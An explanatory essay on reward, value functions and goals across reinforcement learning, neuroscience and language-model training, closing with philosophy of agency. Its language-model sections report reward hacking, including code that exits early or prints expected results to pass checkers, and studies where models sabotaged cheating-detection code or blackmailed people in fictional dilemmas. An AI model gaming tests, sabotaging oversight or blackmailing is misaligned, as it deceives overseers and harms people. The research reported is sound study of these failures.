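An agent that pursues the goal spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Under the proxy, the same behaviour earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. But an agent that stays in the intermediate state earns a proxy reward of 1 on every step, so staying there is the best policy under the proxy. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible in this world.

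The proxy differs from the true reward in only one state, by 2, and its degree of conflation is about 0.10. In this example, any degree above about 0.06 makes the agent stop. With an M of 1,000 and a 0.001 chance of leaving the common state, a degree of about 0.002 is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to the worst result if M is large enough and the chance of leaving is small enough. The intermediate state is one step from the goal, so it has nearly all of the goal's value, and the agent can repeatedly collect a share of that value by staying there.

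An adaptive critic and shaping rewards avoid this problem because the credit they add depends on changes in value, whereas the proxy rewards the agent at every step for the level of value.

A task is vulnerable when the agent can't visit the most rewarding states often but can stay indefinitely in states of high value and low reward. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Patients practise resisting the urge, first for a minute and then for longer. If the AI's reward partly reflects the value of these first steps, it could earn the most reward by repeating one-minute exercises forever, because a cured patient leaves and provides no more reward.

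### Why human choices mix value into reward

Engineers often learn a reward function from people's choices because writing one by hand is hard. In a common method, described by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017, people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. The method then fits a reward function that gives the chosen clips higher total reward. It assumes that people add up the reward within each clip and ignore what would happen next.

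Suppose one clip ends with the charging robot in the corridor and the other ends with it in the broom cupboard. Neither clip contains any reward, but a sensible person prefers the corridor because it leads to the charger. The method can fit this choice only by assigning reward to the corridor itself. A robot trained on that reward might stop in the corridor instead of continuing to the charger.

Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its final state. If both clips show a single step from the same state, the reward in that state is the same and cancels out. The choice then depends only on the difference in value between the two final states, which the method records as a difference in reward. With enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so the degree of conflation is 1.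 Longer clips contain more of the actual rewards and produce a mixture of reward and value, but even slight conflation can do harm.

Something like this happened in video games when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth under a suspect's window instead of jumping up to make the catch.

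How serious the problem is depends on how people actually choose, and the bootstrapping model is only a plausible guess. In 2024, Bradley Knox and colleagues studied another possibility, that people judge each action against the best one available. A reward that matched these judgments exactly would leave the best policy unchanged, because an agent that stopped short of its goal would be taking a poor action on every step. But in their tests, agents trained on approximations of this reward did badly. Marklund and colleagues also accept that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their definition of conflation exactly, and their theorem covers only the three-state example.

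### Do trained agents seek reward?

Even if the reward is exactly what the designer intended, researchers disagree about what an agent trained on it will want. Suppose the charging robot has a loose switch on its casing, and holding the switch down registers as contact with the charger, producing a reward of 1 on every step. With γ at 0.9, holding it forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, whereas a single visit to the charger is worth 1. It is unclear whether the robot, which has always earned its reward by docking, would use the switch if it understood what the switch does.

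Some researchers expect a capable agent to seek reward itself. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, and over many varied tasks, leading to reward may be all that the successful actions have in common. An agent that seeks reward would also adapt fastest when the designers change the task. And a value function is by definition an estimate of future reward, so an agent that chooses by an accurate one should prefer whichever option brings the most reward.

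Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued against this in 2022. In Turner's view, reward changes an agent but need not become its goal. If a robot gets a reward for picking up litter, the reward strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as those for recognising litter and moving towards it. This can happen without the robot representing reward at all. Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory, which holds that an agent's values are a collection of learned dispositions, each active in certain contexts. A disposition to dock at chargers would give the robot no reason to hold the switch, and might even lead it to avoid the switch, since holding it would prevent the robot from docking.

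The actor's learning rule supports part of Turner's argument. It changes the weights only for actions the agent has taken, so a robot that has never touched the switch has learned nothing in favour of it. But if the robot bumps into the switch by accident, the TD error is positive and the same rule makes the robot more likely to touch it again. The argument is also weaker for an agent that plans, because such an agent can work out, without trying the switch, that it produces reward. It will then choose the switch if it scores its plans by predicted reward signals, but not if it scores them by predicted contact with the charger. Both ways of scoring fit every docking the robot has made, so its training record can't show which one it has learned.

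The rats that pressed a bar to stimulate their own dopamine pathways did seek something like the switch. Redish notes that people have done the same, although the sites they stimulated most were not always the most pleasant. These cases show how rats and people behave once they have experienced the stimulation, but not whether they would have wanted it beforehand.

Heroin is often used to argue that learned values can depart from innate reward. Many people know that it would strongly activate their reward system, yet they don't want it. But they also expect addiction, poverty and illness, which an agent seeking long-term reward would take into account too. The example would be stronger if people still refused a drug they knew was harmless.

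### An innate teacher and a learned critic

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, has proposed an account of the brain that allows both outcomes. It divides the brain into a steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and a learning system, which includes the cortex and striatum. Evolution largely fixed the steering system, which produces innate reward and reactions such as hunger and fear. The learning system starts with very little knowledge and builds a model of the world. Part of it acts as a critic, which learns to predict how the steering system will respond to a thought or plan.

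A person considering a plan is therefore guided by the critic's current estimate, which the steering system can correct only later. Someone who has just learned about a new drug may not want it, because the critic has not yet connected it with reward, but may want it a great deal once the critic has made that connection. An agent's wants depend on its history as well as its innate reward.

Social motivation is the hardest thing for this account to explain. An innate circuit can respond to sugar because the tongue has sensors for it, but no sensor detects a friend's admiration. Each brain learns its own way of representing admiration, so evolution could not have wired an innate circuit to the particular neurons involved. Byrnes regards this as a major open problem. One partial answer is that simple cues that innate circuits can detect, such as a smile or a tone of voice, train the critic to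 recognise other social cues.

### Are human preferences critic values?

A bolder proposal is that all human preferences are values in the reinforcement learning sense. On this view, thinking of freedom activates a high learned estimate of future reward in a person who values it. The neuroscientist Read Montague argued in a 2006 book that people can attach reward to almost any idea, and that this sets them apart from other animals. Some evidence points this way. Brain scans show similar activity in the striatum when people receive money and when they receive social approval. In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka found that monkeys' dopamine neurons respond to a cue that predicts early information about a coming drink, even though the information does not change the size of the drink. None of these findings shows that a critic evaluates something as abstract as freedom.

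Even so, people should not be able to reward themselves just by daydreaming, because the TD errors cancel apart from discounting. If imagining a feast raises the prediction from 0 to 0.8, the error is positive, but it is negative when the daydream ends and the prediction falls back to 0. The daydreamer is also still hungry, so the critic should learn to give less weight to imagined food.

Addiction is a more serious problem for the proposal. Keramati and Gutkin's model is meant to explain why people choose a drug they report valuing little. If their preference is the value that drives their behaviour, they prefer the drug and are mistaken about what they prefer. If it is the value they report, preferences are not simply whatever the critic's strongest signal favours. A defender can say that the brain has several critics, but then needs a further reason to count one of them as the person's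 own.

Some preferences also don't behave like forecasts of reward. A correct forecast would include no reward after death, yet many parents care what happens to their children after they themselves have died. A defender of the forecast view could reply that the critic learned to value the children's welfare during the parent's life and still applies that value to the time after the parent's death. The preference would then be a wrong generalisation, like that of the agent that runs past the coin, except that no later experience could correct it and most parents would not accept that it was a mistake.

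## What supplies reward and value in language models?

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know without any reward. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the training program then raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The regress argument does not apply to this stage because the model is learning by prediction. But the text is full of people's judgements, and the model learns to copy those too, so it can write that falling downstairs is bad even though no reward taught it to avoid falling.

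Reinforcement learning comes later, with the language model as the actor. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. When the model finishes an answer, a separate system scores it, and this score is the reward.

### How developers score answers

A reward model turns people's preferences into numbers, in the same way as the method that fits a reward function to choices between clips. Here people choose between two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model is usually another language model that outputs a single score. The formula that links scores to choices is usually

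probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time, rising to 88 per cent with a two-point lead. Developers then freeze the reward model and use its score as the reward. The model can score millions of answers that nobody has read, but its scores may be wrong for answers unlike those that people compared.

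Written principles can replace many of the human comparisons. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle, such as avoiding harm. These choices then train a reward model, as human choices would. Other developers have a language model grade each answer directly against a list of criteria.

In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often check the model's work. It compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs the code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward depends only on what the program checks, so code that recognises the tests and prints the expected results gets the same reward as code that works.

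All these rewards are innate relative to the language model, like the frozen network's scores for the cleaning robot. But the standards behind them are often learned. A reward model learns its standard from human raters, and a language model that applies a principle relies on what it learned about words like "harmful" in pretraining. If developers retrain the reward model between rounds, its scores are innate only within a single round.

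Developers often penalize the model for moving too far from what it was before reinforcement learning. *GRPO-λ* (2025) describes this penalty as a guard against reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The penalty makes the pretrained model part of the fixed standard.

### Replacing the critic with a group

Early systems that learned from human preferences mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a critic alongside the language model. After each token, the critic predicts the reward that the finished answer will get. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) notes that the critic takes a lot of memory and compute because it is roughly as large as the language model. The critic is also hard to train, partly because a checker gives only a yes or no at the end of a long answer. *GRPO-λ* adds that the language model starts out skilled, whereas the critic often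 starts as a copy of a reward model, which has not learned to predict how well this language model will do.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the critic. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the training program compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

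Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If only one of the four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so a rare success counts for more. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

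Like a critic, the group's mean reward estimates the value of the prompt under the current policy. But GRPO makes this estimate from a few samples and then discards it, and it has no estimate for any later point in an answer. The table compares the critic with GRPO on an answer that starts well and then goes wrong. The critic's initial value for the problem is 0.5, γ is 1, and the GRPO advantage comes from the group of four above.

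| Part of the answer | Critic's prediction afterwards | TD error | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the problem correctly | 0.8 | +0.3 | −1 |
| Makes an arithmetic mistake | 0.1 | −0.7 | −1 |
| Gives the wrong final answer | None (reward is 0) | −0.1 | −1 |

The TD errors single out the mistake, while GRPO discourages the correct set-up as strongly as the mistake. This evens out only over many samples, because correct set-ups appear more often in correct answers. The problem grows when a model works as an agent, taking many turns to use tools and read the results. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) estimates that in a task of 100 turns with a yes-or-no reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times lower than in a single-turn problem.

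GRPO's baseline is probably not the only reason that language models can learn without a critic. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) points out that REINFORCE, a much older and simpler method, also works unexpectedly well on them.

### When a learned critic still helps

Most open-source developers stopped using critics after DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. In 2025, Yu Yue and colleagues reintroduced the critic in a method called VAPO. A model trained with VAPO scored 60 per cent on problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, about 10 percentage points more than a model of the same size trained with the best group-based method.

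Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that such comparisons usually test only one batch size (the number of answers that go into each update). In more than 1,200 training runs with different batch sizes and tasks, they found that PPO generally did better with small batches and that GRPO caught up as the batches grew.

They explain this by asking how closely an update points in the direction that would really improve the policy. If 1 is a perfect match, the expected match is roughly

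match = c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the batch size, c is the best match the method could reach with unlimited answers, and ν measures how noisy the method is. A critic reduces the noise, but bootstrapping from an imperfect critic lowers c. Suppose PPO has a c of 0.8 and a ν of 100, while GRPO has a c of 1 and a ν of 1,000. With 100 answers per update, the match is 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. With 10,000 answers, it is 0.80 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO. The two methods reach the same match at 1,500 answers.

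In short mathematics problems, GRPO needed 256 answers per update to match a version of PPO that relied lightly on its critic, and about 1,000 to overtake one that relied heavily on it. In long tasks, where a model typed commands into a computer for up to 64 turns, GRPO needed 2,048, the largest batch tested, to match PPO. The critic was worth the extra computation when the computing budget was small, but GRPO was the better choice with larger budgets.

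The language models in these experiments had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the long tasks had one training run per setting. The critics also received information that the policy did not, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem, so a critic without that information might do worse.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) goes further and makes the critic the source of reward. It freezes a critic and uses its forecast to score each answer, without a checker. In mathematics, rounding the forecast to yes or no worked as well as PPO with a checker. The unrounded forecast gave higher accuracy but less stable training. In both versions, a learned value becomes the innate reward for later training. A longer run could produce the semantic drift that Rohde and Di Paolo found, as the model's answers become less like those the critic learned from.

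### After the reward stops

Companies normally release a language model without the critic or the system that scored its answers, so it no longer receives the training reward. Its weights usually stay fixed while people use it. If a user praises an answer, the model processes the praise like any other text. The company may use such reactions to train a later version, and some systems use a reward model to pick the best of several answers, but neither changes the model's weights during the conversation.

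A released model therefore has no counterpart to extinction in animals. Whatever training led it to favour must persist in its weights or come from its context, meaning the instructions, documents and conversation it is processing. Its weights might still contain something like a critic, and several groups looked for one in 2026.

### Signals of success inside a model

Each layer of a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, call each position in this list a neuron. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model would solve a problem. The probe learned by temporal-difference (TD) learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. It predicted about as well from less than 1 per cent of the neurons as from all of them, and they named this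 small group value neurons.

They also looked for TD errors, which they measured by having the model complete the same solution several times from each paragraph break. If it succeeded 3 times in 10 from one break and 8 times in 10 from the next, the paragraph in between would have an error of about 0.5. They trained a second probe to predict the larger errors, again from a small set of neurons, which they named dopamine neurons. When they used this probe to choose among four possible next paragraphs at every step, accuracy averaged 72 per cent across three models, compared with 66 per cent for random choice.

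To test whether the model needs its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of them to zero, one layer at a time. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75 per cent to an average of 20 per cent across the four layers tested. Doing the same to random neurons made almost no difference. They also tested recall of facts in one of the layers, and zeroing the value neurons there had little effect on it.

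The researchers call this causal evidence preliminary. The value neurons overlap with positions that hold unusually large numbers, so removing them might disrupt reasoning regardless of what they represent. A neuron in one of Rohde and Di Paolo's robots would have passed similar tests, although it only relayed a sensor's signal. Forecasts from the value neurons were also only modestly accurate before the model began its answer. Given one problem the model solved and one it failed, these forecasts ranked the solved one higher about 67 per cent of the time. Forecasts based on question length alone did so 62 per cent of the time.

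*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) takes a different approach, using the language model Qwen3-8B and 300 artificial conversations. In each conversation, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and gets +1 or −1 for each attempt. Once the player has worked out the rule, it meets the rule at some point in its next paragraph. The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations before and after that point, and called this difference the value axis.

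The axis also worked outside the game. On contest mathematics problems, the model's position on the axis dropped just before it wrote phrases like "Wait" and changed its approach. When the researchers raised its position, it changed its approach less often and more often said that its answer would be correct. Lowering its position had the opposite effects.

Preference training could shift this signal. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to pick a particular word from a list, using a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. That word had the highest value on the list in 21 per cent of trials before training and 36 per cent afterwards. When these models had to use the word they were trained to pick in variable names, they wrote code with fewer explanatory comments, as if they were more confident in the code.

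This signal resembles a critic's forecast, but it does not seem to measure how attractive an option is. Raising the value of a word in the user's list did not make the model choose that word more often. The study focused on one fairly small model, and the axis may include features specific to the guessing game. The study also did not establish whether the signal came from pretraining or later training.

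Experiments by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov suggest that pretraining can produce a signal of this kind. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, they trained several models in a maze designed to have no good or bad associations, then extracted the internal patterns for rewarded and punished paths. Adding the punishment pattern during unrelated tasks made the models refuse more, express more uncertainty and describe themselves more negatively. Adding the reward pattern had the opposite effects. Both patterns worked even in models that had never trained on the maze, so the training seems to have linked the maze to a representation the models already had of things going well or badly. The researchers do not claim that the models experience anything.

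Causal tests matter in this work because a model may represent a quantity without using it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found an internal representation of how spread out a model's next-token predictions were. Altering that representation did not change the spread, but altering a representation of surprise did. This surprise is an error in predicting text, not reward.

### How far trained dispositions spread

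A released model's behaviour in new situations depends on how its training generalises. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program exit early so that the checker counted it as a pass. When the model began to cheat, it also behaved worse in other tests. It went along with malicious requests, and in 12 per cent of attempts at one task it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating, although its training had never rewarded sabotage.

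Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks largely stopped the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated. The same behaviour earned the same reward but had different effects outside these tasks, so what a model learns also depends on the context of the reward.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that models that learned to cheat, and only those, became more misaligned, meaning that they acted against their developers' intentions in other ways. Instructions that presented cheating as acceptable again limited this wider misbehaviour. The researchers also trained a model beforehand on documents meant to instil the idea that cheating was acceptable. The model expressed this belief even when challenged, but the belief did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

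Good behaviour can also spread. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with Claude models that sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional dilemmas. They attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tool use. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on patterns learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. It misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

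Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Choosing the examples with the company's reward model worked worse, probably because that model was also a poor judge of such situations. Examples in which the AI explained its ethical reasoning cut the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of them to about 1 per cent. A set one twenty-eighth that size, in which the AI advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well and gave better results in a broader audit.

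Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. The researchers do not claim these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

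OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar approach. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations similar to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI. Later training may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic's harmlessness tasks could have reinforced what the documents taught, while OpenAI's reasoning tasks had a different purpose. The models and documents also differed.

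Documents can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), models first trained on documents about different specifications of how an AI should behave. They then received identical further training but could still learn different values. That further training was consistent with more than one rule, as was the training of the agent that ran past the coin.

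Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt, which used examples close to the test, fits this description, but their later methods show that this outcome isn't inevitable. However, they can't fully explain why those methods worked, so it is hard to predict how a model will behave in untested situations.

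## Does an agent need innate values to have goals of its own?

A released language model keeps working on tasks after its training reward has stopped, so it seems to have goals that no longer depend on reward. Whether these are real goals, and whether they are the model's own, depends on what a goal requires. Someone who says that an agent needs innate values might mean any of three claims:

- An agent needs some unlearned standard before it can learn from evaluation.
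- An agent needs innate reward before it can have goals at all.
- An agent's goals are its own only if they come from its need to keep itself in existence.

The regress argument supports the claim about learning. Ginsburg and Jablonka (*The Transition to Experiencing*, 2007) add a reason why evolution can't do all of an animal's evaluating in advance. Some birds that feed on insects fleeing from fires learn to fly towards smoke. Many such associations are new, so natural selection has had no chance to give them a value. The animal therefore needs internal criteria to judge, during its own life, whether a new association is good for it. Ginsburg and Jablonka think that feelings play this role in animals, and that robots capable of learning by association have nothing similar.

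None of this shows that goals require reward. An engineer could program the charging robot to find the charger on a map and drive there whenever its battery falls below 20 per cent. If someone blocked the corridor, the robot would plan another route. Reaching the charger is its goal in the ordinary sense, although it receives no reward and learns nothing. One could object that the goal belongs to the engineer, but that is a separate dispute.

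### The reward view of goals

Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes the different claim that maximising one reward in a rich environment is enough to produce most or all of the abilities we call intelligence. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff rivals who might steal them. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness might learn to encourage children to make less mess. Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities. If they are right, an agent's intelligence reveals little about what its reward is, let alone whether its goals are its own.

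Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories, which are sequences of what an agent observes and does, and among gambles on histories. They proved that a reward function can express these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
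|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C |
| Independence | An agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate |
| Continuity | If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble on the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana |
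| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference between them by a discount factor for that step |

The first four conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. They guarantee that some reward fits the preferences, but this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. With the last condition, the reward depends only on the latest step, t. The utility u of that step followed by a history h is then

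u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This has the same form as the value of a state, except that the discount factor can differ from step to step.

A simple goal can violate the last condition. Suppose the charging robot should pass people on the same side in two corridors, whether left or right. Keeping left in the second corridor must then earn more than keeping right if the robot kept left in the first, and less if it kept right. A reward that depends only on the latest step can't do both, but including the robot's earlier choice in its state solves the problem. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar case.

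The theorem starts with preferences and constructs a reward to match them, so it doesn't show that an agent needs a reward to have preferences. It also covers both the agent's preferences and its designer's, so it can't show whose goal a reward expresses. Silver and colleagues note that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, so even a stone lying still can be described as maximising a reward.

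### Goals that can't be ranked

Hamidi and Deacon accept the theorem but argue that the goals of living things violate its conditions. They say completeness fails because evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. This seems true, but the reward hypothesis is about the preferences of one agent, which never has to choose what kind of organism to be.

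A single number can't represent some human preferences. Suppose a person can't decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a violinist. If they valued the two careers equally, a small pay rise for nurses should settle the matter. If they are still torn after the pay rise, they didn't value the careers equally, and they didn't prefer either one. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore recommends being open to other ways of describing an agent's goals.

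An agent can have several aims. An autonomous taxi has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use, and Silver and colleagues would give each a weight and add them up. Weights work less well when one of the aims is a limit the agent must stay within. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes their view that methods that keep objectives separate are only for special cases.

### Why a limit can require a mixed strategy

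Hamidi and Deacon's other objection is that survival limits act as constraints. An animal might need to gather as much food as it can while keeping its average risk no higher than 1. Suppose it gets 10 units of food a day in an open field, at a risk of 2, and 4 units under the trees, at no risk.

| Strategy | Average food | Average risk | Within the limit? | Food − 3 × risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
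| Always under the trees | 4 | 0 | Yes | 4 |
| In the field half the time | 7 | 1 | Yes | 4 |
| Always in the field | 10 | 2 | No | 4 |

The best strategy within the limit is to choose the field at random half the time. The last column shows an attempt to turn the goal into a single reward by subtracting 3 for each unit of risk. With that penalty, all three strategies tie, including the one that breaks the limit. With a smaller penalty the animal should always go to the field, and with a larger one it should always stay under the trees. No reward for the two choices can make the random strategy the only best one, because its expected reward is an average of the rewards for the two choices and can't exceed the larger one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by Csaba Szepesvári, explains this problem in detail.

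The goal also violates independence. The animal prefers the trees to the field because the field breaks the limit. But its preference reverses when each option is combined with an equal chance of the trees. The first option is still always the trees, with 4 units of food, while the second becomes the field only half the time, with 7 units and an acceptable risk.

A reward that changes over time can get around the problem. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* shows that a fixed reward can't express a broad class of goals that includes these. Szepesvári describes a method that raises the penalty for risk when the average risk is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. In a simple simulation with two actions, the method settled on the right mixture if the penalty adjusted faster than the policy, but the policy kept swinging between the extremes if it adjusted faster than the penalty.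 An animal that became more afraid of the field after each risky day would be using a crude version of this method.

It is less clear that survival involves limits of this kind. The argument holds only for limits on an average, and most lethal limits apply at every moment. A mammal whose body temperature was 17 °C half the time and 57 °C the other half would die, even though its average would be healthy. A single reward with a large penalty for death can express a limit that applies at every moment, and it still lets the animal accept a small risk of death for enough food. An animal that refused any risk of death would violate continuity, but it could hardly ever leave its shelter.

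### Goals that come from staying alive

Hamidi and Deacon also argue that if an engineer supplies an agent's reward, the agent's standards of success are "borrowed, not generated". Adding a reward for curiosity doesn't change this, because an engineer designed that reward too.

Their position is close to the enactive view in philosophy and cognitive science, which holds that a system has goals of its own only if it must act to keep existing. In 2002, Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela argued that purposes arise from the way living things produce themselves. A bacterium constantly rebuilds itself from materials it takes in, and it falls apart if it stops. Sugar is therefore good for it, whether or not anyone describes it that way. A thermostat is no worse off in a freezing room, so on this view it has no goals of its own.

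Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that a bacterium either still produces itself or has stopped, so self-production alone doesn't explain how things can go better or worse for it while it lives. He added a condition called adaptivity, which requires a system to detect when it is approaching the limits of its survival and act to move away from them. In 2009, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke used these ideas to set two requirements for artificial agents. The agent must produce and maintain its own identity as a system, and it must regulate its interactions with the world in relation to a limit on its survival.

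Barandiaran applies the same idea to the parts of an organism. On one common account, the function of a heart is to pump blood because ancestors whose hearts pumped blood had more offspring. Barandiaran instead defines a part's function by how it helps the organism maintain itself now. He argues that this is more fundamental than selection, because an organism has to maintain itself before selection can act on it.

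Hamidi and Deacon look for the simplest system that would qualify as an agent with goals of its own. They exclude a candle flame because it uses up the fuel it depends on as fast as possible. Their candidate is a hypothetical virus-like particle in which a set of molecules speed up one another's production. One by-product assembles itself into a shell that holds the set together. If the shell breaks, the reactions start again and produce a new one, so the particle restores the conditions for its own existence. Hamidi and Deacon accept that this is far from human agency and that they haven't shown how a brain might do something similar.

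One objection is that evolution also sets goals from outside. A rat didn't choose to like sugar any more than the charging robot chose its reward. Defenders of the enactive view can reply that evolution has no purposes for the rat to borrow, and that the rat needs energy now, however that need arose. But if origins don't matter, a robot's goals aren't borrowed just because an engineer was involved. By the enactive standard, a machine that had to keep itself in existence would have goals of its own, even if an engineer designed it that way.

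People also pursue goals that threaten their survival. A hunger striker who risks death for a cause seems to have a goal of their own if anyone does. Some enactive writers answer that people sustain habits and social identities as well as bodies, and that a hunger striker is protecting one of these. This is plausible, but if so, it becomes harder to deny that machines can have goals of their own, because a robot could also have habits that persist only as long as it keeps acting on them.

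### Goals that come from reward learning

Other philosophers think that reward learning is enough for agency or desire, whatever the reward is for. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that those trained by supervised learning are not. Both meet an older standard from the philosopher Fred Dretske, because they learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but only reinforcement learning also depends on what an output leads to.

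When a network learns to label photographs, the label it gives one photograph doesn't affect which one it receives next. But the charging robot's turn at a junction determines what it sees next, and reward can teach it to turn away from the charger to get around an obstacle. It makes that turn because of where similar turns have led. On Butlin's account, this is enough for agency, even though an engineer chose the reward.

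Timothy Schroeder proposed a reward-based theory of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. On this theory, to want something for its own sake is for one's mind to treat it as a reward. A desire usually also moves a person to act and brings pleasure when it comes true, but neither effect is what makes it a desire. If a parent wants a sick child to be well, for example, news that the child has recovered contributes to the signal that drives learning, much as food does. A paralysed person can still have desires on this theory, because good news can have the same effect on them.

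Both accounts can easily accommodate the hunger striker, since a reward doesn't have to serve survival. Rewards that somebody imposes are harder to accommodate. If an experimenter implants a device that stimulates a rat's reward system whenever the rat turns left, the rat learns to turn left because of what turning left leads to. Many people would still hesitate to call this the rat's own goal. A defender could add that a goal must fit with the agent's other goals, or that the agent must be able to revise it. But then reward learning isn't enough to make a goal the agent's own, even if it is enough to give the agent a goal.

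### Does predicting text give a model a goal?

Richard Sutton argued in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that large language models lack goals. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token, Sutton replied that this is "not a substantive goal", because predicting the tokens doesn't influence them. He argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so a model can't check what it has learned against experience.

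Sutton allows goals that don't come from the agent's own needs. He calls the reward function "arbitrary" and gives the examples of winning in chess and nuts for a squirrel. His argument therefore supports the claim that goals need reward, but not the enactive claim about survival.

Patel objected that a model that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that such models can have a goal to find a proof and are "in some way given that goal", but said that mathematics differs from learning how the physical world works. This concession is important because developers now give models goals in the same way for many other tasks, including work on a computer. Sutton's argument applies much better to pretraining than to the later training that gives models these goals.

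Even pretraining may give a model something like a goal once it starts to generate text. During pretraining, the training text fixes the next token, but when the model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of its next input. If the model controls a computer, its commands also change what it reads next. Suppose such a model, trained only to predict text, continues an engineer's repair log. After a failed repair, the most likely continuation is another attempt, so the model may keep trying until the machine works. We can call this imitating an engineer who has a goal, but the difference between imitating the pursuit of a goal and pursuing it becomes hard to state if the model also gets around obstacles that no engineer in its training text faced.

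In a comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a reader argues more broadly that a system that only reduces its prediction errors can still become intelligent and build a model of the world. This challenges Sutton's view of intelligence more than his view of goals. A perfect model of the world can predict what each action would lead to, but something still has to determine which outcome to aim for. In a language-model agent, the user's instruction can do this.

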